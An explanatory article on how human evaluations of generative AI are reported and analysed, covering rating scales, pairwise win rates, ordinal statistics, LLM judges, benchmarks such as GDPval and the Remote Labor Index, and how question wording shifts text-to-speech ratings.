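# Reporting and analysing human evaluations of generative AI beyond mean scores

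## What is a human evaluation of generated output?

Human evaluation measures how well a generative AI system works by asking people to judge what it produces. The system may write summaries, translate documents, read text aloud or draw pictures. Researchers collect a sample of its outputs, each a single item such as one summary or one spoken sentence, and ask people, called raters, questions about them. They then reduce the answers to a few numbers, often one average per system.

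That average is what most readers see, but to interpret it they need to know how the researchers got it. A score of 3.8 out of 5 for "fluency" could come from three students or three hundred professional editors, and the raters may have taken "fluency" to mean correct grammar, an easy read or a style they like.

### One study from start to finish

The European Broadcasting Union's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) reports a study of how AI assistants answer questions about the news. The EBU, an association of public broadcasters, ran the study with the BBC, and 22 broadcasters in 18 countries took part.

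The organisers chose ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, and tested the free versions because most people probably use those. They picked 30 questions that real audiences had asked, including "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" and "Where is Elon Musk from?". In May and June 2025, each broadcaster put the questions to each assistant, usually in the broadcaster's own language, with a prefix asking the assistant to use that broadcaster's sources where possible. The results include 2,709 of 2,760 possible answers. The rest are missing because an assistant refused to answer, a response failed to generate, or a rater fell ill.

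A criterion is a quality that raters judge. This study had five: accuracy, sourcing, the separation of opinion from fact, editorialisation (the assistant adding a slant that its source does not have) and context. Raters answered questions about each one. For accuracy, they were asked "How factually accurate is this response?", with a further question about direct quotes. For sourcing, they were asked "Are the claims in the response supported by the source the assistant provides?". They could answer that a response had no issues, some issues or significant issues, or that they did not know. The set-up of a study is everything that raters encounter, including the wording of the questions, the answer labels and the order of the outputs.

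The raters were journalists from the participating broadcasters. They know news, which is a good reason to ask them, but they also work for organisations that worry about losing readers to AI assistants. The EBU raises that worry in the same report. A reader who knows both facts can decide how much weight to give the judgements.

Overall, 45% of responses had at least one significant issue. A significant issue under any one criterion was enough for a response to count, so adding another criterion could raise this figure but not lower it. Sourcing was a significant issue in 31% of responses, accuracy in 20% and context in 14%. Gemini had a significant issue in 76% of its responses, compared with 37% for Copilot, 36% for ChatGPT and 30% for Perplexity. Without Gemini, the overall figure falls to about 34%. Rates also varied by question. Excluding sourcing, 48% of answers about whether Donald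 Trump was starting a trade war had a significant issue, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The EBU published all these breakdowns. Without them, readers could take the 45% to mean that the problem was fairly uniform.

### Answer formats and summary numbers

Raters can answer in several formats. These are the main ones, each with an invented sample question:

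| Format | Sample question | Usual summary |
|---|---|---|
| Rating scale | How natural does this recording sound? (1 = completely unnatural, 5 = completely natural) | Mean or median rating |
| Pairwise comparison | Which summary would help you more if you had not read the article: A, B or no difference? | Win rate |
| Yes/no | Does this answer contain a claim that the cited source does not support? | Share of "yes" answers |
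| Marking errors | Highlight every mistranslated passage and label it minor or serious. | Errors per output, by type |

No single format for human judgements dominates. In *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) read 284 recent papers on the generation of longer texts and found yes/no judgements in 26% of them, pairwise comparisons in 22%, Likert scales in 22% and other numeric scales in 21%. (Many papers call any scale of ordered answers a Likert scale.) In speech research, the average of 1-to-5 ratings is called the mean opinion score (MOS).

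Pairwise comparison suits work that is hard to score in isolation. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) used it to test AI systems on 220 professional tasks, such as preparing a spreadsheet or a legal document. Experts in the relevant occupation saw a system's work next to a human professional's, without labels, and said which was better. Each system produced three outputs per task and three people graded each output, which makes 1,980 comparisons per system. The best system at the time, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of them. A win rate is ambiguous unless the researchers say how they count ties. It is also relative, so a bad output can win if the other is worse. *GDPval* limits that problem by comparing each output with a professional's work.

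Marking errors takes more effort from the rater, but it shows where an output went wrong. A low rating does not.

Four statistics appear in nearly every results table. Suppose five raters give one summary the scores 1, 4, 4, 5 and 5. The mean is the sum of the scores divided by five, which is 3.8. The median is the middle score when they are sorted, which is 4. The standard deviation describes how far scores typically lie from the mean. Here it is about 1.6 points, which is large for a five-point scale, because one rater gave a 1. A 95% confidence interval is a range around an estimate, calculated by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated studies. For the EBU's 45%, the textbook formula gives roughly 43% to 47%. That range is probably too narrow, because the formula treats the 2,709 responses as independent even though they all answer the same 30 questions.

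Ordinal data have an order but no known distance between neighbouring points. For example, "significant issues" is worse than "some issues" by an unknown amount. In interval data, equal differences between numbers represent equal differences in the thing measured, as with degrees on a thermometer. Most ratings appear to be ordinal, and researchers have long argued over whether to average them.

### Why people still judge outputs

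Human judgement is slow and expensive. In *GDPval*, an expert took more than an hour on average to make a single comparison, while software can score a text in a moment.

The best-known automatic metrics, BLEU and ROUGE, count the words and word sequences that an output shares with a reference, which is a text that a person wrote for the same input. If the reference is "The committee approved the budget on Monday", the output "The committee rejected the budget on Monday" shares six of its seven words but means the opposite. "Its members passed the spending plan at the start of the week" is a fair paraphrase but shares almost no words with the reference.

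*Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam, 2022) reviews two decades of evidence on automatic metrics. It cites a 2019 study by Kryscinski and colleagues, who collected human ratings for 100 news summaries and found no significant correlation between ROUGE and ratings of relevance, faithfulness to the article or quality of language. Automatic metrics do better at ranking machine translation systems. The paper also separates intrinsic evaluation, which judges a text by itself, from extrinsic evaluation, which measures how the text affects people doing a task. Most human ratings are intrinsic, so even a careful rater is giving an opinion about whether a text is useful, not testing whether it helps someone complete a task.

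A newer alternative is the LLM judge, a language model that scores or compares outputs in place of human raters or beside them. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, traced its rise through 3,334 papers on text generation. Before 2023, fewer than 1% of papers used an LLM judge. In 2025, 46% did, and the share using human evaluation had fallen from 51% to 43%. Papers with an LLM judge were somewhat more likely to include human raters as well, so LLM judges have not simply replaced human evaluation.

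LLM judges can take meaning into account, which BLEU cannot. But researchers who rely on one need to know whether its scores match human judgements, and they can only find out by collecting some. *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026) treats human preferences as an important reference for checking automated evaluators. Yang and colleagues found 679 papers with an LLM judge, of which only 254 compared it with human judgements. Where researchers did compare, the judges agreed with people moderately well on overall quality and much less well on specific criteria. For fluency and coherence, the typical correlation was around 0.4 or lower, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation.

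An automated grader's agreement with human experts should be compared with how often the experts agree with each other. The grader in *GDPval* agreed with human experts 66% of the time, nearly as often as the experts agreed with each other (71%). The number of comparisons also matters. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) reuses the *GDPval* tasks with a different LLM judge and reports that the judge matched human experts on 23 of 32 comparisons, or 71.9%. With so few comparisons, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 84%, so the judge may match the experts as often as another expert would, or only a little more than half the time.

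In *PAST-Bench* (2026), two authors independently scored 48 outputs without seeing the judge's scores or which system had produced each output. Their scores were within 0.25 points of each other for 97.9% of outputs, while the judge's score was within 0.25 points of their average for 68.8%. They kept the judge as a grader but stated that it was no substitute for people.

An LLM judge's errors can also favour one system. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026), an LLM judge gave work that participants had produced with GPT models an average score of 3.85, while three human raters gave it an average of 3.52. For work produced with Claude models, the averages were 3.56 and 3.40. The judge scored both higher than the human raters did, but the difference was larger for GPT, so the GPT work's lead was 0.29 points in the judge's scores, more than twice the 0.12 points in the human scores.

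*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) proposes combining the two sources by having the judge rate every output and people rate a random sample. In the simplest version, researchers average the judge's scores over all outputs, then correct for its bias by adding the average difference between human and judge scores in the sample. The correction can only be as good as the human ratings behind it. Mei and colleagues likewise argue that a poorly documented human study is a weak standard for validating anything else.

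### The case for fuller reporting

People have been rating machine-generated text since the 1960s, but Hämäläinen and Alnajjar (2021), in *Human Evaluation of Creative NLG Systems*, found no settled way of describing these evaluations. They call for fuller reporting more directly than most. Their survey is small, covering 23 papers from 2020 on natural language generation (NLG) of creative text such as poems, puns, stories and rap lyrics. Twelve of the papers came from the International Conference on Computational Creativity and 11 from the International Conference on Natural Language Generation.

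Most of the papers did not show the questions that raters answered. They listed criteria such as "coherence" or "typicality", which a person cannot simply read off an output, and few explained why they had chosen those criteria. Two papers on poetry borrowed their questions from a 2012 study that gave no reasons for them. One paper, on generating reviews of scientific articles, did not describe its rating method in any detail.

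None of the 23 papers mentioned testing the set-up before the main study, though some teams may have done so without reporting it. None gave statistics on who the raters were. One study had 154 raters, the most of any, while several had two or three. Sample sizes ranged from 2 outputs to 250. One team working on puns had raters judge ten examples it had picked by hand as the system's best, so readers can learn very little about the system beyond the quality of its best puns.

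Hämäläinen and Alnajjar seem most bothered by how little anyone learned from these evaluations. Nearly every paper reported only its scores and, if it compared several systems, which one did best. The one exception they found was their own 2020 paper, written with colleagues, on rewriting generated Finnish poems in dialect. That team ran two evaluations of the same kind of material. When raters scored poems on a five-point scale, standard Finnish beat dialect on every criterion. When raters saw a standard and a dialect version side by side and chose which one they associated with various qualities, they more often picked the dialect version as original, creative and poem-like. The team concluded that the result depended on the format of the question and on familiarity, since scores fell as the dialect moved further from standard Finnish. This finding is about how to evaluate poems and gives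 little direct help in generating better ones.

The survey ends with six recommendations:

1. Define what the system is meant to achieve, and derive the criteria from that.
2. Ask questions that are as concrete as possible.
3. Test the set-up on a few people first (a pilot study), to catch questions that raters misread, find too hard or tire of.
4. Run more than one kind of evaluation, for instance a rating scale and a pairwise comparison.
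5. Report everything: the exact questions, the instructions, the labels on the scale, the order of the outputs, who the raters were and how they might be biased.
6. Analyse the results beyond the mean, median and standard deviation, starting with the best and worst outputs.

This advice comes from two researchers who had read 23 papers and some of the literature on surveys in other fields. They did not test whether following it gives better results, and they say nobody yet knows enough to prescribe a single procedure. Their complaint about missing information does not depend on their sample alone, because audits of hundreds of later papers have found similar gaps.

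The second recommendation is the most debatable. Their example is the pun "Becoming a vegetarian is a big missed steak". They would rather ask whether it is funny because "missed steak" sounds like "mistake" than whether it is funny at all, since people can laugh for reasons the system had nothing to do with. That is sensible for researchers who want to know if their method works as designed, but a company that wants to know whether customers will laugh should just ask whether the joke is funny. A reader who sees only a humour score of 3.4 cannot tell which question the raters answered.

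## What does a mean score hide?

Suppose a study collects 100 ratings for each of two systems, on a scale from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). These numbers are invented:

| Rating | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 20 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 45 | 10 |
| 4 | 45 | 35 |
| 5 | 5 | 30 |
| **Mean** | 3.50 | 3.50 |
| **Median** | 3.5 | 4 |
| **Standard deviation** | 0.67 | 1.47 |

A results table with only the means would show a tie. But a fifth of B's ratings are 1s, the lowest rating, and A has none. B also has six times as many 5s. B has the higher median, but its median would still be 4 if all its 1s became 3s. The standard deviation shows that B's ratings are more spread out, though not where they fall. A system with fifty 2s and fifty 5s would have the same mean as B and almost the same standard deviation (1.50), but no 1s.

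Even the full histogram doesn't show which raters gave the low scores or which outputs received them. Suppose five raters each judged the same 20 outputs from B. The twenty 1s could come from four outputs that all five raters thought were terrible, or from one rater who gave every output a 1. In the first case, the developers have four failures to look into. In the second, the other four raters gave B an average of about 4.1, and someone needs to find out whether the fifth misread the scale, stopped paying attention or has a real objection. The pooled ratings are identical in both cases, so no summary of them can distinguish the two. The researchers have to record who gave which rating to which output.

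Each rater may also have understood the question differently, and Hämäläinen and Alnajjar ask what an average of 3.5 would mean in that case.

### Order and distance

A mean treats the step from a rating of 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5. Ordinal data do not establish that these steps are equal, because raters chose between ordered answers and researchers assigned the numbers.

That decision can determine which system has the higher mean. A researcher who thinks an output rated 1 is useless might number the five points 0, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which puts A ahead by 3.50 to 3.30. Another who thinks a 5 is exceptional might number them 1, 2, 3, 4 and 6, which puts B ahead by 3.80 to 3.55. Both numberings keep the answers in order, and the ratings are the same in both cases.

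In 1946 the psychologist S. S. Stevens argued that researchers should only use statistics whose results stay the same when the answers are renumbered without changing their order. *Levels of measurement and statistical analyses* (Williams, 2021) illustrates this rule with four people who rate their satisfaction with life. The two pet owners are more satisfied than the two people without pets. If the answers are numbered 1 to 4, a t-test (a standard test for a difference between means) finds no significant difference, with a p-value of 0.106. If they are numbered 0, 1, 1000 and 1002, the p-value falls below 0.001. A test that uses only the ranking of the answers gives a p-value of 0.33 both times.

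However, switching to medians or ranks does not fix the comparison of A and B. *Meaningful Comparisons With Ordinal-Scale Items* (Schnuerch, Haaf and colleagues, 2022) gives an invented example in which 100 Marines and 100 college students say how often they feel sad. The median student answers "often" and the median Marine "rarely", and the means also suggest that students are sadder. But 30 Marines answer "always", compared with 20 students, and any test of which group is typically sadder will miss this difference.

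Schnuerch and colleagues recommend comparing the whole distributions first. For each point on the scale, researchers calculate the share of ratings at or below it. If one system's share is never larger than the other's, and is smaller somewhere, that system stochastically dominates the other. Its ratings are then better however the points are numbered, as long as their order stays the same. Neither A nor B dominates the other, because 5% of A's ratings are 2 or lower, compared with 25% of B's, but 50% of A's are 3 or lower, compared with 35% of B's. The ratings alone don't show which system is better, so someone has to decide how much a very bad output matters compared with a very good one.

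The ends of the scale cause a separate problem. Metric models, such as the t-test, treat ratings as evenly spaced measurements. Liddell and Kruschke (2018), in *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models*, showed that using them on ratings can produce false alarms, missed differences and reversals, in which the group with the lower true average comes out ahead.

An invented example shows how mean scores can rank two systems in the wrong order. Suppose opinions of each system's outputs follow a bell curve, and raters convert each opinion to the nearest whole number from 1 to 5. Opinions of system P average 4.5 with a standard deviation of 2, and opinions of system Q average 4.3 with a standard deviation of 0.5. P is better on average, but a rater who thinks one of its outputs deserves a 7 can only give it a 5. The scale cuts off so much of P's upper end that its expected mean rating is 3.97,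 compared with 4.29 for Q. The mean ratings therefore favour Q, and collecting more of them would only make researchers more confident in the wrong ranking.

Liddell and Kruschke found a similar conflict in real ratings of two films. A metric model and an ordinal model gave strongly opposite answers about which film people preferred, and the ordinal model fitted the ratings much better. They warn that researchers cannot reliably detect such errors while treating ratings as metric. They recommend ordinal regression, which estimates the opinions behind the ratings and the cut-off points that separate one rating from the next. This method assumes that those opinions lie on a continuous scale, which is more plausible for the naturalness of a voice than for a mixture of qualities such as "overall quality".

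These warnings have had limited effect. Liddell and Kruschke surveyed articles in three psychology journals that mentioned Likert scales, and every one that analysed ordinal data (68 articles, according to the workshop notes *Ordinal Models*) used a metric model. In *Better Assumptions, Stronger Conclusions*, Syiem and Velloso (2026) sampled 94 papers from the 2024 CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction. Of 527 statistical tests on ordinal data, 319 treated the data as metric. Nearly half of those 319 were tests that researchers often choose because they seem safe for ordinal data. For example, the Wilcoxon signed-rank test subtracts one rating from another and then ranks the differences.

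### When does a higher average mean a preference?

Most people who read a table of mean ratings assume that the raters preferred the system at the top. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022), in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, asked what must be true of the raters for that to follow. They used utility theory from economics, which represents preferences as numbers. An output's utility is how good a rater finds it. They treated a system as a lottery, since each prompt draws one output from all those the system could produce. Averaging a rater's scores estimates the lottery's expected utility, the average utility of all possible outputs weighted by their probability.

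A theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gives the conditions under which people choose between lotteries as if they were maximising expected utility. There are four:

- **Completeness:** for any two systems, the rater prefers one or is indifferent.
- **Transitivity:** a rater who prefers X to Y and Y to Z also prefers X to Z.
- **Continuity:** if Y falls between X and Z, some mixture of X and Z is exactly as good as Y.
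- **Independence:** mixing the same third system into both X and Y, in equal proportion, does not change which one the rater prefers.

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky argue that independence, the assumption that a preference between two systems stays the same when the same outputs are mixed into both, often fails. Suppose a company prefers chatbot X to chatbot Y, and neither ever produces offensive text. If both start producing a few offensive replies, the company may be unable to use either and no longer care which is better. A five-point scale makes this worse, because an offensive reply and a merely useless one both get a 1.

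Averaging scores across several raters also requires them to agree on the best and worst possible outputs and give those outputs the same scores. Otherwise their scores aren't comparable. On a scale from 0 to 100, one person may only use 0 to 10 and another 90 to 100. In machine translation, researchers can get close to this agreement by showing every rater a correct and an incorrect translation. They can't do this for story writing, because there is no single best story.

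Even a rater who meets all these conditions can produce a misleading average, because whole-number ratings involve rounding. Suppose the rater has an exact utility between 0 and 5 in mind for each output and rounds it up. Write *u* for the utility and *r* for the amount that rounding adds. If X is truly better than Y, the mean ratings reverse the order when

mean *u* of X − mean *u* of Y < mean *r* of Y − mean *r* of X.

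In this invented example, each system produces two outputs:

| | Utilities | True mean | Ratings | Mean rating | Mean added by rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2.0 and 4.0 | 3.0 | 2 and 4 | 3.0 | 0.0 |
| Y | 1.1 and 4.1 | 2.6 | 2 and 5 | 3.5 | 0.9 |

X's true lead is 0.4, but rounding gives Y an extra 0.9, so Y wins by 0.5.

The order can also reverse if raters round to the nearest whole number instead of rounding up, for example with utilities of 2.4 and 4.4 for X and 1.6 and 4.6 for Y. The reversal depends on where the utilities fall between whole numbers. With hundreds of outputs of widely varying quality, rounding should shift both systems' mean scores by about the same amount and mostly cancel out. The reversal also requires a true lead of less than one point, which is common when researchers compare a new system with a slightly older one. The proof shows that reversals can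 happen but does not estimate how often they do.

### The GPT-3 story experiment

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky proposed a different method, system-level probabilistic assessment. Each rater reads several outputs from two systems and then estimates the percentage chance that one system writes better than the other. Researchers average these estimates and test whether the result differs from 50%. The rater decides how to weigh a brilliant story against a dreadful one, so researchers don't have to assume that a mean score does this correctly.

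They tested the method on GPT-3, a 2020 language model that OpenAI offered in four sizes, called ada, babbage, curie and davinci from smallest to largest. The analysis covered 90 crowdworkers, people recruited online for small paid tasks. Each read stories written for five prompts by all four models and by people, without being told that one of the five "systems" was human. The workers rated the stories from 1 to 5 and also estimated the chance that one system was better than another.

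The researchers expected five results. Raters should prefer each model to the next smallest, which makes three, and should prefer human stories to ada's. They should be indifferent between human stories and davinci's. The new method recovered all five, and mean ratings recovered two:

| Comparison | Expected | Chance that the first is better | Difference in mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada and human | human better | 42.0%* | −0.822*** |
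| babbage and ada | babbage better | 68.8%*** | +0.644*** |
| curie and babbage | curie better | 63.0%*** | +0.322 |
| davinci and curie | davinci better | 57.5%*** | +0.244 |
| human and davinci | no difference | 54.4% | −0.389* |

One star marks significance at the 10% level and three stars at the 1% level. At the more usual 5% level, the new method would no longer show a significant preference for human stories over ada's. Mean ratings would then give the expected result of no significant difference between human stories and davinci's, so the score would be four to three instead of five to two. Mean ratings also put the four models in the expected order, although two of the differences between adjacent models were not significant.

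Ethayarajh and Jurafsky say that a lack of statistical power does not explain those two failures. Power is the probability that a study detects a difference of a given size if it exists, and they calculated it as close to 1, using the differences they had observed. This is hard to reconcile with the results, because tests with that much power to detect differences of the observed size should have found the observed differences significant.

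A larger problem is that nobody knew which texts the raters truly preferred. The expectation that raters prefer larger models came from earlier evidence that these models write more coherent and creative text. That expectation is reasonable, but readers may not like every increase in size. The expectation about davinci is weaker because it rests on a study in which people could not tell davinci's text from human text, and people can prefer one of two stories without knowing who wrote them. When mean ratings put davinci above the human writers, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky treated this as a likely error, but the raters may have preferred davinci's stories.

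The experiment shows that the two methods can disagree, but it is much weaker evidence that the new one is right. The new method gives the probability of a preference but not its size, and its results depend on how much the raters have read. In a second experiment, with images, raters who saw only one example from each system were surprisingly certain which was better, perhaps because they did not imagine how much each system's images could vary. And if a system fails disastrously once in 50 outputs, only about one in ten raters who see five outputs will see a failure.

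### Win rates

Pairwise comparison avoids the question of how far apart the points on a scale are, but a win rate discards even more information than a mean.

A win rate can hide how the researchers counted ties. Suppose X wins 40 comparisons against Y, ties 30 and loses 30. Its win rate is 40% if ties count as losses, 55% if each tie counts as half a win, 57% if the researchers drop ties and 70% if they count ties as successes. All four methods are legitimate. *GDPval* counted ties as successes when it reported 47.6% for the best system, so that figure cannot be compared directly with a win rate that counts each tie as half a win.

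Win rates also hide how much better one output is than another. A rater who barely prefers X and one who finds Y unusable both record a win for X. This makes rare disasters almost invisible, and Ethayarajh and Jurafsky note that people may reject a system that wins most comparisons if it sometimes fails catastrophically. Suppose X and Y are assistants that answer medical questions. In 95 of 100 comparisons X's answer is slightly clearer, and in the other five X recommends a dangerous dose, so X's win rate is 95%. If an expert scored the answers out of 100, with X ahead by 2 points in the 95 cases and behind by 80 in the other five, X's mean would be 2.1 points lower than Y's. The mean is far from perfect, but in this case it reflects the severity of the dangerous answers and the win rate does not.

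### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index, which tests whether AI agents can do paid freelance work, shows how much a single percentage can hide. The best agent scored 2.5% when Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues introduced the test in *Remote Labor Index* (2025). About a year later, in November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2.

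The index has 240 projects, including architectural plans, animations, audio production and data analysis. Most came from freelancers, who supplied the client's instructions, the input files and the finished work. Three raters compare the AI's work on each project with the professional's and choose one of three answers, and the majority decides. The first answer is that the AI's work falls short of the professional's, so a reasonable client would not accept it. The second is that it satisfies the instructions as well as the professional's work and such a client would accept it. The third is that it meets that standard and is also better overall. The headline figure, the automation rate, is the percentage of projects that receive the second or third answer.

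This standard is demanding and fairly concrete, so the result is easier to interpret than a mean quality score. A score of 41.3% means that for roughly two projects in five, most raters thought the AI's work was at least as good as the professional's and that a reasonable client would accept it. It is not the share of all freelance work the model can do, because the index covers 23 of the 64 categories on the freelancing site Upwork and leaves out, among others, projects that involve talking to the client or working in a team.

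The share also hides how bad the failures are. A nearly finished video and an empty file both count as zero. Mazeika and colleagues reviewed the raters' written explanations for the 2025 results and found that 45.6% of the AI's submissions were of poor quality, 35.7% were incomplete and 17.6% had corrupted files. A submission could have more than one of these problems. A client might be able to repair some of the incomplete submissions, but can't use a corrupted file.

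Every project also counts equally, whether it cost $200 or $10,000. In 2025 Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both scored 2.1%, but the projects Grok completed were worth $858 and Sonnet's were worth $1,280. Manus, the leader at 2.5%, earned only 1.2% of the total value. The original paper reports these dollar figures alongside the pass rates. It also ranks the agents by pairwise comparison, because a pass rate shows little about progress when agents fail almost every project.

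High agreement between raters does not remove these doubts. Mazeika and colleagues report 94.4% agreement, but almost every submission failed. Two people who each passed a random 3% of projects would agree about 94% of the time. They also predict that agreement will fall as the AI's work becomes more complex, so the 2025 figure is weak evidence of how often raters would agree about a system that passes 41.3% of projects.

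The score also depends on how the agent was run. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, an update from the Center for AI Safety earlier in 2026, reports a score of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. The model had up to 24 hours and $150 per project, while the other two models tested had $50. A second agent criticised its drafts until they were good enough or the money ran out. This is a fair test of what a model can achieve, but a user who sends one request should expect worse results.

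The update also shows why the index still pays people to judge the work. The organisation built an automated judge and calibrated it on older models. Human raters passed 6.25% of GPT-5.5's projects, while the automated judge passed 17.9%. The automated judge ranked the models almost correctly but badly overestimated how many projects the newer ones had completed. One of GPT-5.5's submissions included an attractive picture of a bathroom made by an image generator, but the 3D model it was supposed to show was crude and misshapen, which a judge could notice only by opening the 3D file.

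An average can be just as hard to interpret as a pass rate. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested AI systems on real tasks from their workplace, the research organisation Epoch AI. The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average against a detailed marking scheme. That average could come from finishing about two-thirds of the tasks and failing the rest, or from leaving every task about a third unfinished, and the difference would matter to an employer. Hong (2026) tested six models in a follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and found that none met Epoch's standard for its employees. One of the six was Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index. The two tests use different tasks and standards, so the results do not contradict each other, but seeing only one of them could leave a reader with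 a very different impression of the model than seeing only the other.

### The case for means

Williams does not think researchers should follow Stevens's rule rigidly. A researcher who numbers the answers 1 to 4 may not care whether the result would hold if they were numbered 0, 1, 1000 and 1002. Statistical tests make assumptions about how data and errors are distributed, but rarely about levels of measurement. Stevens himself admitted that psychologists often used means on ordinal data and got useful results.

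These are good arguments against a ban. It would be silly to reject a mean because it changes under a numbering that nobody would choose. But the two numberings that reversed the order of A and B each moved one end of the scale by one point, and a reasonable person could defend either. Williams also accepts that ordinal data can break the assumptions that matter, including in the way Liddell and Kruschke describe, and asks researchers to state their assumptions and check whether they are plausible.

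With a few hundred independent ratings, the usual confidence interval for a mean works reasonably well even if the ratings look nothing like a bell curve. This robustness is another defence of means, but it only helps researchers estimate the average of the numbers they assigned, which may not be what they want to know. According to Syiem and Velloso, researchers mainly disagree about scores that combine several related questions, and largely agree that metric models are unsuitable for a single question. Many evaluations of generated text ask just one question per criterion.

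The best defence of mean scores is that some decisions depend on an average. If a publisher has to correct thousands of outputs, its total editing time is the average time per output multiplied by the number of outputs. Suppose an editor needs 60 minutes to fix an output rated 1, 30 minutes for a 2, 10 for a 3, 5 for a 4 and none for a 5. A's outputs take 8.25 minutes on average and B's take 16.25. The publisher is right to use a mean, but it needs the mean editing time, because the two systems have the same mean rating.

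A designer who generates ten slogans and keeps the best one has the opposite priority. If the ratings reflect real differences between outputs, B is the better choice because it has a 97% chance of producing at least one 5 in ten attempts, compared with 40% for A.

Means are safest when one system's ratings are better across the whole scale, because any set of numbers that keeps the ratings in order will then rank the systems the same way. They can also serve as a quick summary when the distributions have similar shapes. Readers can check either condition only if the researchers publish the distributions.

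### What to show instead

The simplest improvement is to report the number of ratings at each point on the scale. A five-point scale requires five numbers per system, and readers can use them to calculate the mean, the median, or an average based on values they choose for the scale points. If there are many systems, a stacked bar chart can show the same distribution.

The shares of low and high ratings are worth reporting in the text, since they often matter most to users. For A, 5% of ratings are 1 or 2 and 50% are 4 or 5, compared with 25% and 65% for B. Even if 100 independent ratings include no 1s, the true rate of 1s could still be as high as about 3%, which would mean many bad outputs for a system with a million users.

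For pairwise comparisons, researchers should report wins, ties and losses separately. They can also ask raters whether a preference is slight or strong, and whether either output is unacceptable. Asking about unacceptable outputs would reveal the dangerous doses that a 95% win rate hides.

Results for each output show whether system B's ratings of 1 came from four terrible outputs or one hostile rater. In a table with a row for each of the 20 outputs and a column for each of the five raters, four terrible outputs would appear as four rows of 1s, and a hostile rater as one column of 1s. Researchers can use code numbers if the outputs or the raters' identities are confidential.

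Per-output results can also reveal patterns that the headline figure hides. The Center for AI Safety grouped the Remote Labor Index projects by how long the professionals had taken to complete them, and found that the models' success rates did not fall for longer projects. The models could finish in minutes some digital art and coding work that would take a person hours, but they failed at some jobs that a skilled person can do quickly, such as transcribing music.

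## How much do the question and the choice of raters change the result?

Even a table of every rating leaves out the question the raters answered. Researchers usually give the name of the criterion, as in "fluency, 1 to 5", but readers can't reliably tell from the name what the raters judged.

For *Twenty Years of Confusion in Human Evaluation* (2020), Howcroft, Belz and colleagues read 165 papers on text generation and tried to work out what each evaluation had measured. The papers used 204 names for criteria, which the team reduced to 71 distinct criteria. "Fluency" had 15 meanings. Some papers used it for grammar, some for ease of reading, some for how human a text seemed, and many for several of these at once. "Readability" had ten meanings and "coherence" had eight.

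These counts are rough because the team often had to guess. When nine of its members independently coded the same ten papers, their agreement on the criteria was only 0.12, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They improved their guidelines afterwards, but a reader with no guidelines is very unlikely to work out what a paper meant by "fluency".

Raters also have to guess what terms like "fluent" and "coherent" mean. Hämäläinen and Alnajjar ask whether Americans find American English more fluent than British English, and whether a story seems more coherent to someone who shares the beliefs it expresses.

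"Naturalness" causes the same problem in speech research. Suppose a synthetic voice reads the news with perfect rhythm but mispronounces the prime minister's name. *PashtoTTS-Bench* (2026), a test of synthetic speech in Pashto, tells listeners to rate naturalness "regardless of any content errors or mispronunciations", so the voice could get a 5. In *TTSDS2* (2025), naturalness includes whether listeners feel that a real person is speaking, so the mistake counts if it makes the voice sound synthetic. *SpeechSplice* (2026) uses a single rating for naturalness and acoustic quality. Its label for a 4 is "Slightly unnatural, but high quality", and no label fits a perfectly natural voice with background hiss.

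All three studies print their instructions, so readers can see the difference, but many studies don't. Kirkland, Mehta and colleagues (2023), in *Stuck in the MOS pit*, surveyed speech papers and often could not tell whether listeners had rated naturalness or overall quality. *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech* (2025) adds that researchers often say they tested naturalness when they asked listeners about something else.

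### Four wordings for the same recordings

Chiang, Huang and Lee (2023), in *Why We Should Report the Details in Subjective Evaluation of TTS*, tested how much such details matter when people rate text-to-speech (TTS) systems. They had 50 sentences each read by a person and by three systems (FastSpeech2, Tacotron2 and VITS), which made 200 recordings. They collected 1-to-5 ratings of all the recordings under 12 set-ups, with nine people rating each recording in each set-up. The systems date from 2018 to 2021 and are far behind current ones, but the experiment is about the method of rating them.

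To test the wording, they recruited four groups of nine people on Prolific, a website for paid research tasks. All lived in the United States and spoke English as their first language. Each group rated every recording under one of these wordings:

- **Short labels:** "How natural (i.e. human-sounding) is this recording", with a one-word label for each point on the scale.
- **Natural:** almost the same question, with fuller labels that run from "Very unnatural speech" to "Completely natural speech".
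- **Distortion:** a question about quality based on the level of distortion, from "Very annoying and objectionable" to "Imperceptible".
- **All factors:** the "natural" wording plus an instruction to consider fluency, prosody (the rhythm and melody of speech), intonation, distortion and noise.

| | Short labels | Natural | Distortion | All factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastSpeech2 | 3.11 | 3.06 | 3.00 | 2.96 |
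| Tacotron2 | 3.16 | 3.23 | 3.20 | 3.10 |
| VITS | 3.40 | 3.14 | 3.98 | 2.95 |
| Human recording | 4.28 | 3.96 | 4.57 | 3.89 |
| Average time (minutes) | 32 | 43 | 52 | 52 |

The four wordings give three different rankings. VITS comes first with short labels and in the distortion test, second under the "natural" wording, and last when listeners consider all factors. The other two systems change little. This could be because VITS has a clean sound but a less convincing rhythm, though the experiment did not test this.

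Chiang and colleagues interviewed the group that had the short labels. These listeners said they had mainly considered fluency, pronunciation, robotic sounds and noise, which is close to the list in the "all factors" wording. Yet they put VITS first, while the group given that list put it last.

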